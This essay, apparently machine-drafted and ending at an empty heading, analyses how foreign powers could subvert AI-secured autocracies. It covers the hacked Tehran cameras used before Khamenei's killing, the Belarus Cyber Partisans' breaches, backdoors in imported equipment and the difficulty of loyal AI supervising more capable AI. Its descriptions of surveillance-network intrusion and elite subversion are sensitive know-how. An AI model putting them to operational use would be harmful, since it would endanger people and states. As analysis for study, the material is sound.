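# How foreign powers could still subvert regimes protected by AI

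## How rulers fall and what AI surveillance and automated force would change

Foreign subversion is covert action by one state to weaken, steer or remove another state's rulers from within. It usually relies on people such as a general who will move his troops, a minister who wants to leave the regime, or a technician with access to the files. It can work because every ruler needs people to read intercepted messages, guard the palace and, if necessary, fire on crowds, and a hostile power can try to influence any of them.

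Artificial intelligence could take over much of this work. Software can already match faces across a city's cameras and sift more messages than any secret police could hire people to read, and armed drones or robots may in time carry out orders that soldiers would refuse. An AI-secured regime is a government whose rulers rely on AI surveillance and automated force, more than on human loyalty, to stay in power. Its enforcement infrastructure is the cameras, databases, networks, software, robots and command systems it uses to watch and coerce people. Such a regime would have less to fear from its own people and army, but it is much less clear what it would still have to fear from other states. This matters because rulers who remain exposed to one another's intelligence services might see reason to promise to leave each other alone, or even to come to each other's rescue.

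No present state fully fits the definition. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) traces how six AI systems came into use in six countries, including China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a policing system in Xinjiang, and Russia's Sfera, which recognises faces in the Moscow metro. These systems direct officers to people, and the officers make the arrests. Both governments still depend on very large numbers of police, soldiers and officials choosing to obey. What has happened to governments so far is therefore only partial evidence about AI-secured ones. It is useful mainly for identifying which part of a regime's security failed and whether that part was a person.

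### How autocrats have lost power

Most autocrats who lose power against their will are removed by regime insiders, people from the leader's inner circle, the government or the repressive apparatus. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 316 authoritarian leaders who left office by nonconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, a definition that excludes natural deaths, elections, votes by a ruling body and hereditary successions. He could establish how 303 of them lost power. Insiders removed 205, or about two-thirds. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratize. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16, about 5%.

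That last figure probably understates foreign involvement. Svolik sorted leaders by who removed them, and he calls every removal by insiders a coup, whether or not soldiers took part. A coup that a foreign service encouraged or paid for would presumably be counted among the 205. The count can't show how often outsiders were involved, but it does indicate that they would have needed help from insiders.

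Extending Svolik's data to 2012, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* that military coups accounted for almost half of all autocrats' exits in the 1960s and 1970s, but less than 10% in the decade before 2012. The share who left amid a revolt rose from 4% to 12% after the Cold War and reached a quarter in 2010–2012. Coups' share fell partly because there were fewer juntas left to have them. Military regimes made up 38% of autocracies between 1940 and 1990 and under 10% when Kendall-Taylor and Frantz wrote. They also attribute the fall partly to Western governments' habit of suspending aid after coups, and the rise in revolts partly to the spread of social media, which makes it easier for large numbers of people to find out that others share their anger.

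These figures don't overturn Svolik's. They are shares of all exits, including deaths in office and term limits, and they count military coups rather than all removals by insiders. The spike at the end is the Arab Spring, a single wave of linked events. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz still rank removals by insiders as more common than revolts when they count decisions that elites make behind closed doors. But the figures suggest that an autocrat in 2012 should have worried more about revolts than his predecessor did in 1965, and revolts are the threat AI surveillance seems most likely to help him counter.

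Removing a ruler also doesn't necessarily remove the regime. *New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) covers 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. It defines a regime by the formal and informal rules that determine which group leaders can come from and who influences policy. When assassins killed the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat, Hosni Mubarak, who came from the same inner circle, succeeded him and the regime survived. When the Shah of Iran fell in 1979, clerics replaced his whole circle with their own. Only about 45% of leadership changes ended the regime, and more than half of the regimes that broke down gave way to another autocracy, so fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy.

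Democracy followed fewer than one in five coerced regime breakdowns (invasions, coups, uprisings and insurgencies), but nearly three-quarters of those that came through elections or rule changes by insiders. Geddes and colleagues warn that they did not control for other differences between these regimes, so differences between the countries may explain as much of the gap as the method does. Still, on these base rates, a foreign power that pushes a ruler out by force should expect to deal with another autocrat afterwards.

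Elections account for a larger share of endings when counting regimes rather than individual rulers. Reviewing a later book by the same three scholars, Anna Grzymala-Busse writes in Majalla's *Paths to Power* that about a third of autocracies end with a coup and about a quarter with an election. Svolik's much higher share for insiders is compatible with this, since his count excludes elections and many coups replace one member of the ruling group with another without ending the regime.

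Geddes and colleagues call a dictatorship personalist when one man has discretion over policy and appointments, and no party or officer corps can constrain him. Automated force would push a government in this direction, because orders would pass through fewer people. In personalist dictatorships, the leader and the regime tend to fall together, and more than 80% of regime endings involve some form of coercion. Of the leaders who lose office, 69% face exile, prison or death, compared with 37% in dominant-party regimes. An AI-secured ruler would therefore probably be harder to remove than most, would be more likely to bring the regime down with him if he fell, and would have unusually strong personal reasons to pay for protection.

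### What automated force would close

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman ask why governments have failed to last, and whether the same causes would still apply in a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define AGI as AI that can do all tasks at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They list four past sources of instability but don't present the list as complete.

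- Foreign intervention covers invasion, which ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years, and subtler influence. They cite the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because they could see richer and happier societies abroad.
- Ageing and death hand power to successors who may want something else.
- Technological or social change can favour new values, as the printing press helped Protestantism to spread.
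- Internal rebellion takes in both coups and revolutions.

Automated force would directly affect internal rebellion and only indirectly affect the other ways rulers fall. Finnveden and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rebellion. In the first kind, essential supporters such as the army launch the revolt or stand aside when they could have stopped it. If machines that share the regime's goals replace these supporters, nobody is left who could do either. The second kind could succeed even if every supporter resisted it, so to rule it out the regime needs both loyal machines and overwhelming superiority over its population.

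Romania's 1989 revolution shows where AI could help a ruler survive. Riots broke out in the town of Timișoara after years of shortages, and Nicolae Ceaușescu called a rally in Bucharest to condemn them. The crowd of roughly 100,000 turned on him. He promised higher salaries, which didn't work, and then ordered the security forces to disperse the crowd. Protests spread across the country, and according to Svolik, the army then refused to keep using force. Within three days Ceaușescu was under arrest, and he was executed after a summary military trial. An AI-secured regime could interrupt this sequence at two points. Surveillance might identify the organisers in Timișoara before the riots spread, and if it didn't, an automated force in Bucharest would have no soldiers who could refuse orders.

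*AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, provides evidence that AI surveillance helps governments suppress protest. It matched Chinese local governments' purchases of facial-recognition AI with records of local unrest. Because the two could be correlated for many reasons, the paper used variation in the weather, which affects whether people protest but has little else to do with what police departments buy. Local unrest led governments to buy more facial recognition. Where they had bought more, weather that would normally have brought people onto the streets produced less unrest. The firms that won the contracts then innovated more, for both the state and commercial customers, and became more likely to export. This suggests a loop in which government purchases for repression lead to better tools for it.

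It is unclear how far these findings apply to a national crisis. The study concerns local unrest in a country that already had a large and obedient police force, so it measures what cameras add when officers follow orders, and Ceaușescu's officers stopped following them. Fewer protests may also mean that people are hiding their discontent, which someone could exploit later. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz had already noted that the social media posts that help protesters gather can also help a dictator track them.

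Newer research focuses more on how such systems operate than on whether they prevent protest. Sania and colleagues neither confirm nor dispute the Chinese result, but they report two findings that matter to an outside attacker. The systems they studied combine administrative data for use in law enforcement and political punishment, and systems that executive authorities run centrally, particularly inside security and military institutions, often escape formal oversight. Both features make repression easier, but combining data means one breach can expose a great deal, and the lack of oversight means few people are in a position to notice it.

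Coups are a harder case because there is no equivalent of the weather study for them, so the argument has to rest on how coups work. Plotters need to find one another without the ruler finding out, and they need armed units that will follow them or at least stay in barracks. Surveillance of the elite makes secret plotting harder. Automated force makes the second requirement harder to meet, because a general whose drones accept only the ruler's orders has no force to offer the plotters. This would take coup-proofing, the old practice of arranging armed forces and security services so that none can overthrow the ruler, further than any ruler has managed with human troops.

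Somebody would still install the software, hold the credentials and decide what counts as the ruler's order, at least until AI does those jobs too. Fewer people could betray the regime, but each could do more damage. Plots can succeed with few people. According to Majalla, Muammar al-Qaddafi took power in Libya in 1969 with a small group of allies and 48 rounds of ammunition.

The best time to subvert a regime may be while it is still automating its security. In Svolik's theory, a dictator's allies can stop him from taking power at their expense only by threatening to replace him. A commander who can see that the ruler will soon have machines that obey only him has a reason to act before then. But Svolik also argues that even a little doubt about whether a rebellion would succeed makes allies hesitate, which is how some dictators gradually take so much power that nobody can threaten them.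 Better surveillance would add to that doubt. A foreign intelligence service could reduce it, for instance by letting one worried general know about another.

If the ruler survives the switch to automation and the machines work perfectly, automation would have saved the 205 leaders in Svolik's count who fell to insiders and the 62 who fell to uprisings or public pressure, or 88% of the total. The other 36 fell to assassins or foreign intervention. This calculation is generous and isn't a forecast, because foreign powers that could no longer count on a coup would put more effort into the remaining methods. Svolik's own examples also suggest that, without uprisings, foreign intervention and natural death would still end the rule of established autocrats, his term for dictators whose allies can no longer credibly threaten them. He notes that Saddam Hussein fell to a foreign occupier, Qaddafi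 fell to a popular uprising and Joseph Stalin died of a stroke.

### The assumption of no rival

Finnveden and colleagues argue that an AGI-based institution could feasibly last for millions of years, provided it has "uncontested military and economic dominance". They imagine something like a world government, or an arrangement that most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to set up. They say foreign intervention would no longer matter if the world were highly unified.

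The argument depends mostly on this condition. A dominant institution could build loyal AI systems that far outnumber people, and could assign one to watch each person if necessary. It could keep copies of everything important all over the Earth, so that only a worldwide disaster would destroy it. It could also stop anyone from amassing weapons or building a competitor. A state in a world of several great powers can do these things only inside its own borders. Its rivals' laboratories, intelligence services and arsenals are outside those borders, as are many of the factories that make the components it needs.

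Finnveden and colleagues also observe that a loyal AI may struggle to supervise a more capable one, because it may not understand the purpose or consequences of what it sees. They conclude that the dominant institution might have to stay at the cutting edge of AI, possibly by banning everything better. A regime whose rival has stronger models can't ban them, so it would have to defend its command systems with tools less capable than the attacker's. Even for an institution with no rival, they name cybersecurity as their main uncertainty about destructive threats, because centralised power might be open to hacks that a more decentralised world would survive.

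William MacAskill takes up the same issue in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He expects advanced AI to give leaders the ability to prevent internal rebellion unless somebody deliberately constrains it, and treats other countries as a separate source of disruption. Two things could remove that source, in his view: one group's global hegemony, or defences so much stronger than attacks that a balance of power could last indefinitely. He also thinks a country could lock in its institutions within its own borders without being a hegemon, and that this could last if the country kept a stable share of world power. (He discusses treaties that AI systems would enforce as well, which bear on whether rulers could trust one another's promises.)

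Strong defences would help less against subversion than against invasion. A state that no army could conquer might still employ officials who want money or a foreign passport, and run software with flaws in it. To keep a ruler safe, defence would also need the advantage against bribery, hacking, supply-chain sabotage and assassination. There is no obvious reason why all of these should become harder at the same time as invasion does, and AI might make some of them easier.

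A way of removing or coercing rulers that stays open after AI has closed the others is a residual vulnerability. Five of them seem to remain open to foreign states:

- An elite split, meaning a break among the commanders, ministers and security chiefs whose cooperation the ruler still needs, gives an outside power somebody to support.
- A hostile service that gets into the enforcement infrastructure, whether by hacking it or by hiding a backdoor (a secret function that serves someone other than the owner) in something the regime buys, can blind it, read it or turn it against the ruler.
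- Succession forces control of the machines to change hands, and outsiders can bring that moment forward or try to influence who inherits.
- Economic pressure can cut off the chips, parts and energy that automated security consumes, along with the money that keeps the remaining humans cooperative.
- Secret contact with insiders, the people who have access to the ruler, the security services or the systems that run them, can get a foreign state information, a password or a betrayal.

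The only evidence for judging how large each opening would be comes from governments still staffed mostly by humans. The question for each case is therefore whether more automation would have prevented what happened, moved the weak point, or made things worse.

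## Tehran's hacked cameras and the killing of Ali Khamenei

On 28 February 2026 an Israeli air strike killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader since 1989, in the first strikes of a joint American and Israeli war on Iran. Israeli intelligence had reportedly spent years watching his bodyguards through Tehran's traffic cameras. Iran had built up its camera network to catch protesters and unveiled women, so this is the clearest case so far of a foreign state turning a regime's enforcement infrastructure against its ruler. But most of the evidence comes from anonymous sources, and the cameras were only one of several things the strike depended on.

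### How Iran built the network and lost control of it

Kang and Mednick (2026) report in the Associated Press article *Iran built a vast camera network to control dissent* that Iran installed tens of thousands of cameras in its capital in response to waves of protest, the latest in January 2026. Noon Post's *How Did "Israel" Turn Iran's Surveillance Cameras into an Assassination Tool?* (2026) ties the network's growth to the "Woman, Life, Freedom" protests, which began in 2022 after a young woman arrested over her headscarf died in custody. Cameras in the subway use facial recognition to identify women who aren't wearing the mandatory hijab.

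Western sanctions made it hard for Iran to get up-to-date hardware and software. It often relied on Chinese-made electronics or older systems, and pirated copies of Windows were common, all of which made hacking easier.

Hackers got into Tehran's cameras repeatedly. In 2021 an Iranian exile group leaked footage of abuses inside the city's Evin prison. In 2022 another group claimed to have hacked more than 5,000 cameras around the city, and posted gigabytes of footage and internal data on Telegram. According to Iranian lawmakers and an Israeli documentary, both cited by Kang and Mednick, Israel used Tehran's cameras during the 12-day war of June 2025 to find a meeting of the Supreme National Security Council, then bombed it, injuring President Masoud Pezeshkian.

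Iranian officials discussed the danger openly. In September 2025 Mahmoud Nabavian, a senior member of parliament's national security committee, said that Israel controlled every camera at the country's intersections, Kang and Mednick report. By November officials were warning that Khamenei himself was a target. Pezeshkian said that during the June war he had feared for Khamenei's life and feared that the country's institutions "would start fighting among each other", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Warns of Attempts to Target Supreme Leader Khamenei*.

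Iran nevertheless put up more cameras to monitor crowds during protests in December 2025, according to the Irish Times' *AI spying tools unnerve Putin as surveillance risks mount* (2026), a Financial Times investigation. A regional official said that Israel hacked the new feeds in real time and learned from them who belonged to the Basij, the paramilitary force that Iran uses against protesters. When the Basij set up checkpoints in March, many members had stopped wearing their usual camouflage jackets, but Israel could still identify them by combining traffic and dashboard cameras with car registrations and drone footage.

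Iran may have failed to fix the problem because its security services had other priorities. Middle East Eye's *How Israel's shock attack on Iran exposed deep infiltration and intelligence gaps* cites a source who said that they had put unveiled women and dissidents ahead of foreign spies, and that overlapping, competing agencies had got in each other's way. Overlapping agencies are also a standard defence against coups, so Iran's efforts to protect itself from its own officers may have left it more vulnerable to Israel. An AI-secured regime might avoid this trade-off because it would have less need to set one armed service against another.

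### The strike of 28 February 2026

The Financial Times published the fullest account of the operation two days later, and Pakistan's The News International reprinted it as *Israel hacked Tehran cameras, telco systems to hit Khamenei* (2026). Two people familiar with the matter said that Israel had hacked nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras years before, and that the encrypted footage went to servers in Tel Aviv and southern Israel. One camera's angle was particularly useful because it showed where the bodyguards and drivers of senior officials parked their own cars when they came to work near Pasteur Street, where Khamenei had his offices.

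Algorithms then filled in a file on each guard with his address, hours, route to work and, most importantly, the official he usually protected. Intelligence officers call this a "pattern of life". Bodyguards are useful to watch because they take fewer precautions than the officials they protect, and their movements reveal where those officials will be.

No team of analysts could have watched that much video. *Israel hacked Tehran traffic cameras to track Khamenei ahead of assassination* (Berman, 2026) reports that Israel used its own AI tools to sort it, and that the army's signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, did most of the work. Older software could search for a few dozen preset things, such as a particular face or number plate. According to The Irish Times, newer models let an officer search video in ordinary language, for example for two men handing each other a bag or a car that has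 driven past the same spot several times. People who work with these tools said the tools became far more powerful around 2023 and improved again around mid-2025.

Iran had also hacked cameras in Israel, but it got less out of them because it couldn't process a continuous stream of images. Following hundreds of guards around a city takes software, but a person can watch one building through one camera. In the June 2025 war, Iranian operatives got into a street camera overlooking the Weizmann Institute of Science shortly before an Iranian missile hit the institute, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Hackers use cameras to track troops, military targets in Israel, Ukraine*.

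Khamenei didn't live in hiding, and the location of his offices was known. The attackers needed to know when he would be above ground with his senior officials. According to New York Times reporting that Berman summarises, the United States and Israel had meant to start the war on Friday night but waited until Saturday morning because the CIA had learned that Khamenei would be at his compound then and that civilian and military leaders would be meeting there. The two people who spoke to the Financial Times said that the CIA had a human source. One of them added that the hacked cameras and phone networks showed the meeting was on schedule and the officials were on their way.

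Israel also disrupted single components in about a dozen mobile phone towers near Pasteur Street, so anyone calling the bodyguards with a warning would hear a busy signal. Jets that had been in the air for hours then fired as many as 30 precision munitions. Khamenei had two bunkers, and one person told the Financial Times that Israel's bombs couldn't have reached him in either.

Very little of this is on the record. Kang and Mednick had two anonymous sources of their own, an intelligence official and a person briefed on the operation, who told much the same story about the cameras and the parked cars. They could be the same two people, so the reports don't necessarily confirm each other. The Financial Times gives no specific source for the story about the phone towers. *The Four Hour Cyber War on Iran* (Uren, 2026) quotes a public statement by General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs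 of Staff, that space and cyber operations had "disrupted communications and sensor networks", which fits the story but doesn't confirm it. Alexander Bortnikov, head of Russia's security service, the FSB, blamed software "backdoors" in Tehran's video surveillance for part of what happened, but he didn't explain how he knew.

Israel probably had access to Tehran's cameras, since an Iranian politician complained about it five months before the strike. How much the cameras contributed is much less certain. They were one of hundreds of intelligence streams, and the reporters' sources described the American informant as the more concrete evidence. Officials also have a reason to talk about the cameras, because doing so draws attention away from whoever told the CIA about the meeting. In July, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said the intelligence breach "likely still exists", according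 to Israel National News. His statement suggests Iran had not found everything Israel was using.

More automation would have only partly protected Khamenei. Automated guards don't drive to work, so the camera over the parking spaces would have shown less. But when a ruler still meets his commanders in person, they, their drivers and their assistants know in advance where he will be. The informant was presumably one of these people or learned of the meeting from one. To remove this weakness, Khamenei would have had to stop holding meetings or let fewer people know about them, and replacing his police with machines would have done neither.

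### Why surveillance exposes the people who run it

A secret police force that relies on informants keeps much of what it knows in paper files and officers' heads. A camera network stores such knowledge on servers, where one intruder can copy it. Michael Caster, a researcher who has investigated China's sales of surveillance technology to Iran, told Kang and Mednick that data gathered to consolidate control becomes a ripe target for hackers. Some systems, including those Sania and colleagues studied, also pool administrative data, so an intruder may get addresses and car registrations along with the pictures. Once analysts identify someone, they can quickly reconstruct months of his movements and those of the people he meets.

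Governments usually try to protect these systems by keeping them off the public internet. Matt Brown, a security researcher interviewed in Scientific American's *The hacked cameras behind the wave of assassinations in Iran*, suspects that Tehran's cameras were on such a private network. These networks are hard to break into, but an attacker who gets inside can often access the cameras easily, because the designers assumed no enemy would get in and didn't set passwords on them. Paul Marrapese, another security researcher, points out that a single disloyal employee can also open the network from within.

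A foreign intelligence service can practise on imported equipment. Israel could have bought the same camera models that Iran used and paid specialists to take them apart until they found a flaw nobody else knew about. One such flaw can affect many devices. In 2019 Marrapese found serious flaws in millions of cameras, baby monitors and doorbells that used shared software and were made by a few Chinese manufacturers but sold by dozens of brands. Even when a manufacturer issues a fix, somebody has to install it on every camera. ASIS International reports that hackers looking for targets for Iran scanned Hikvision and Dahua cameras for weaknesses, including some that owners could have patched in 2017.

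Intelligence services can also tamper with equipment before it reaches the buyer. In 2024 Israel used shell companies to sell the Lebanese militia Hezbollah pagers and radios with explosives inside. Nobody has published evidence that Israel tampered with Tehran's cameras in a similar way. Bortnikov's word "backdoors" could refer to such tampering, but people also use it loosely for any security flaw.

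Early facial recognition systems sent video to a data centre for analysis, but many cameras now have chips that analyse it on the spot. Some send a digital representation of each face along with the video, so that a computer can identify people even when the image is grainy. An intruder who gets into such a system also gets the identifications, without having to build the software that made them. Brown found more than 150 number-plate readers that were broadcasting the plate, make and model of every passing car to anyone on the internet.

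### Belarus, where hackers took the files and the ruler stayed

Tehran's breach ended in the ruler's death. A very damaging one in Belarus left Alexander Lukashenko, who has ruled since 1994, in power.

The Belarusian Cyber Partisans were a group of about 15 self-taught hackers who had fled the country. According to Charter97, they said disaffected members of the security forces helped them. They started in September 2020, during the protests over that year's disputed presidential election, by defacing a government website. Bloomberg's *Belarus Hackers Seek to Overthrow Local Government*, which drew on interviews with the hackers and a review of documents, reported that by the following summer they had broken into dozens of police and interior ministry databases. They took lists of alleged informants, personal details of top officials and spies, and footage from police drones and detention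 centres. They also claimed access to 5.3 million recordings of tapped phone calls. Some were of senior police and security officials, whom the regime had apparently wiretapped too.

The government tried to hide the break-in. CEPA's *Lukashenka's Secrets Not So Secret Anymore* recounts that many of the interior ministry's services went down between 8 and 16 July 2021, and that the ministry blamed an "abnormal heatwave". This led the hackers to name the break-in Operation Heatwave. The breach of the passport database was especially harmful to the regime because the database marked the records of people who worked for the KGB, Belarus's security service, and for other intelligence agencies. A spokesman for a Ukrainian hacking group told Current Time that these employees were now "completely compromised".

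ByPol, an opposition group of former security officers, built its own facial recognition system from 10 million stolen passport and driving licence photographs, according to *Belarus's New Revolutionaries* (2022). The Cyber Partisans also helped to create Black Map, a collection of personal data on police, officials and other supporters of the regime. Black Map's founders told The Record that an international court might one day use the data as evidence.

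The hackers' stated goal was to overthrow Lukashenko, and there are several plausible reasons why they failed. They told DW, in *Belarus hackers vow to overthrow regime*, that information about Lukashenko and his inner circle was the hardest to get. They had nobody who could arrest or kill him. They got the biggest databases late. By the summer of 2021 the police had arrested thousands of protesters, and opposition leaders were in jail or abroad, so there was no longer a mass movement for the leaks to help. Lukashenko also had Russia's support.

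The Belarus case therefore doesn't show what effect the same files would have had during an uprising, or how a foreign intelligence service could have used them. The Cyber Partisans published much of what they took, which embarrassed the regime but also warned it. A state that wanted to split Lukashenko's elite would probably have kept quiet, listened to the recordings for signs of resentment, and approached the officers one at a time.

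### Maschmeyer's trilemma

The security researcher Lennart Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), explains why operations like these usually achieve less than people expect. Hackers, like spies, work by secretly exploiting weaknesses in a system and using it against its owner. This is cheaper and less risky than war. But they depend on a system that somebody else designed, and they usually fail if that person notices them. Maschmeyer argues that this forces them to trade three things off against one another:

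- Speed is how quickly an operation produces its effects after it starts. Hackers may need months to learn how a complex system works and write code that exploits it.
- Intensity is the severity of the effect on each target, together with the number of targets.
- Control covers both the hacked system and what happens as a result of manipulating it.

Hackers who hurry make mistakes that reduce their control or get them caught. If they go after more machines, more people might notice. Careful control takes time and usually means keeping the operation small. No operation can maximise more than two of speed, scale and control, and Maschmeyer thinks that most end up too slow, too weak or too unreliable to matter politically.

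His evidence comes from five Russian operations against Ukraine, two of which show the trade-off clearly. For NotPetya, in 2017, a Russian hacking team spent six months preparing malware that encrypted computers and spread automatically. It cut Ukraine's economic output that year by about 0.5%, but spread far beyond what the hackers had planned. The United States responded with sanctions and indictments, and Ukraine kept to its pro-European course. The team spent twelve months on the successor, BadRabbit, and gave it a way of spreading that the team could control. BadRabbit hit only about 200 targets and had no measurable strategic effect, and 65% of its victims were in Russia.

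In *A new and better quiet option*, Maschmeyer (2023) distinguishes three strategies of subversion (manipulation, erosion and overthrow) and finds that cyber operations can carry out only erosion. He concludes that cyber operations alone are probably incapable of bringing about regime change. Belarus fits this quite well. The hackers achieved great scale, gave up their secrecy by publishing, and made the people who run the regime feel less safe without removing any of their power over others.

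Maschmeyer limits his theory to operations that manipulate, disrupt or damage a system. Watching people through a camera is espionage, which the theory doesn't cover, so Tehran isn't a clear counterexample even though years of secret access ended with the ruler dead. Jason Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, objected that Maschmeyer's low estimate of what cyber operations can do ignored several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022) replied in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* that bombs work differently from hacking, because their destructive power doesn't depend on secret access to anything the enemy owns. Cyber operations that support a strike therefore follow a different strategic logic.

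The trilemma clearly applies to only one part of the published story, the interference with phone towers, and that part fits it. After a long effort to penetrate the network, Israel interfered with single components of about a dozen towers in one neighbourhood. The operation had excellent control but very little intensity, since without the bombs it would only have caused some missed calls.

So the Tehran case doesn't refute Maschmeyer, but it shouldn't reassure a ruler much. Maschmeyer expected cyber operations to become less attractive as the stakes and urgency rise, yet Israel relied on hacked systems for the most important strike of the war. Uren adds a more useful qualification, that the advantage lasted only a few hours. Bombing disrupts the routines that make up a pattern of life, and targets head for bunkers. Iran also shut down the internet across the country about four hours into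 the attack. This kind of access seems best suited to a single surprise strike by someone who has the means to carry it out.

A foreign power can use hacked cameras to help kill officials without an air force. The Irish Times reports that Ukraine's intelligence services have hacked traffic cameras in Russia and used phone location data to help assassinate senior Russian military officials in Moscow. They haven't killed Vladimir Putin, which suggests that agents on the ground can replace aircraft against a general more easily than against a well-guarded president.

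The Iranian regime also survived Khamenei's death, as regimes did in most of the leadership changes that Geddes and colleagues counted. By August 2026, his son Mojtaba held his father's office, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update, August 21, 2026* (2026).

Automating a regime's armed forces could change this analysis more than anything that happened in Tehran. Maschmeyer notes that hackers can affect only what computers control. In Iran and Belarus, that included cameras and files but not guns, which people still held. If an AI-secured regime armed its machines, an intruder who took over the command system could use the regime's own weapons instead of sending forces. The trilemma would presumably still apply, because a regime would guard those systems more closely than its traffic cameras, and an attacker who lost control of armed robots could cause a disaster.

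It is hard to say how tightly these trade-offs would apply. Maschmeyer expects AI to change their weight without abolishing them, but he wrote that in 2022. Uren cites figures from the security company CrowdStrike showing that intruders now take about half an hour on average to move from where they broke in to another part of the network, down from almost 100 minutes in 2021. AI explains only some of this drop, and the figures cover only one stage of an intrusion, not the months of preparation that Maschmeyer stresses. If AI shortens those months too, attackers will be able to move faster without giving up as much control. Defenders will have the same tools, so it is unclear who would gain overall.

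### What a ruler can do about it, and the price

After Khamenei's death, Russia's security services shut down parts of the special camera system that protects Putin and his closest aides, two people told the Financial Times. One of them said that the system came back on only after engineers had gone through it and tried to seal it off from the internet. The system is small and separate from the nearly 300,000 cameras that watch the rest of Moscow, so sealing it off was probably not very disruptive. Doing the same to the city's cameras would be much more disruptive, because they are useful to the police only if many officers can search them and match the results against other databases. Each of those connections gives hackers another way in. One independent Ukrainian hacker said that cameras in Moscow, even around the Kremlin, "are still working and regularly hacked", according to The Irish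 Times.

A government can also cut the public off from the internet, as Iran did in its blackout and Russia does in its shutdowns. Global Voices' *AI warfare triggers Putin, as Kremlin moves to dismantle the last pieces* (2026) reports that the FSB circulated a map showing where to switch the internet off. Russia also blocked Telegram, over objections from some of its soldiers in Ukraine, but Telegram's owner said nearly 65 million people in Russia still used it every day. Shutdowns hurt the economy and the army, and deprive the police of whatever they were learning from people's phones and messages.

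Another option is to stop buying foreign cameras. India, which isn't an autocracy but has the same problem, set a deadline of 1 April 2026 for banning Chinese ones. A ban makes it harder for one supplier to plant something, but it does nothing about careless passwords or disloyal staff. Few countries can make good cameras and chips, and one under sanctions would probably end up with fewer or worse ones. China does make its own, and it is buying cameras and software that can interpret a scene and find footage from a written prompt. But a security official from one of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, told The Irish Times that "there is always a way in", and that China was putting up the cameras itself and its rivals only had to get into them.

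Rulers could hide. Yahya Sinwar, the leader of Hamas in Gaza, evaded Israel for a year, even though its search tools included software for recognising his walk. Israeli troops eventually killed him in a chance encounter. But a head of state who lives like this can't easily meet his ministers, and he has to trust the people who carry his messages. Even a bunker may not protect him. Hassan Nasrallah, Hezbollah's leader, spent years underground before Israel killed him in 2024 by dropping as many as 80 bombs on his hide-out.

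AI-run security would preserve more surveillance than the other options. Software could look for intruders around the clock, patch cameras as soon as a fix came out, and do the work of technicians whom a foreign service might otherwise recruit. But a breach would do more damage. To run a city's security, the AI would need to search the video, faces and files, and an intruder who gained access to the AI could search them too. The ruler would also have to trust that nobody had tampered with the model.

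A ruler could limit the damage by keeping himself and his inner circle out of the system, with no cameras near their homes and no record of their cars or phones. Anyone who hacked it would then learn much less about where to find him. But the ruler couldn't use it to watch his own commanders and ministers, who by Svolik's count are the people most likely to remove him.

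## Succession in Iran after Khamenei and the record of other autocracies

Iran already had a succession procedure when Khamenei died. An interim council takes over the leader's duties, and the Assembly of Experts, 88 clerics elected from state-vetted candidates, must choose a successor "as soon as possible", according to PBS. IntelliNews' *Mojtaba Khamenei chosen as new supreme leader* reports that the council consisted of President Pezeshkian, the chief justice and the cleric Alireza Arafi. Eight days after the strike, the assembly chose Khamenei's son Mojtaba. The choice was quick, but the Revolutionary Guards, the country's most powerful armed force, had to push hard for it.

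### Eight days in March

*Intrigue, Power Plays and Rivalries* (Fassihi, 2026) gives the most detailed account, based on interviews with twelve anonymous Iranian officials, clerics and Guards members. They said that Khamenei had given his advisers the names of three possible successors, and that his son was not among them. The Guards' generals wanted the son anyway. A moderate camp, which included Pezeshkian and the head of the Supreme National Security Council, Ali Larijani, preferred someone who would end hostilities with the United States. Its candidates were the former president Hassan Rouhani and Hassan Khomeini, a grandson of the Islamic Republic's founder. It also offered Arafi as a compromise, since he had religious standing but no following among politicians or soldiers.

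On 3 March, hours after Israel bombed the assembly's headquarters in Qom, the clerics met remotely and gave Mojtaba the two-thirds majority he needed. State media prepared to announce the result at dawn, but Larijani stopped them, arguing that the announcement would endanger Mojtaba because Donald Trump and Israel's defence minister had threatened to kill any successor.

The moderates used the delay to challenge the result, arguing that the constitution required the clerics to vote in person. Then two of the late leader's closest aides told the assembly's board that he had not wanted any relative to succeed him, and produced a written will to that effect. One assembly member publicly compared these efforts to a "coup".

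Pezeshkian may have hurt his own side on 7 March when he apologised to the Gulf states for Iranian attacks and promised to stop them. This infuriated the generals, who demanded an immediate final vote. Hossein Taeb, a former head of the Guards' intelligence service, called all 88 members to tell them that voting for Mojtaba was a religious duty. *Iran's new leader, still silent, was elevated by the Revolutionary Guards* (Hafezi and McDowall, 2026) cites a former official who said the Guards had threatened critics. Iran International, a broadcaster based outside the country, reported that at least eight members planned to boycott a session in protest.

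On 8 March the clerics wrote names on paper and sealed them in envelopes with wax, and couriers took the ballots to be counted. Mojtaba got 59 votes, the smallest number that equals at least two-thirds of the assembly's 88 seats. An assembly member said on state television that 85–90% of those taking part had backed him. If both figures are right, only 66 to 69 members voted. Some of the others couldn't attend or didn't know about the vote.

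The elite split over the regime's most important decision, but none of these accounts describes anyone ordering troops to move. The moderates argued about voting rules and the late leader's wishes, lost, and then pledged loyalty to the winner. Having a procedure probably helped, because it gave both sides something to fight over besides control of Tehran. The moderates may also have given in because they knew the other side had armed backing.

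### What foreign powers tried to make of it

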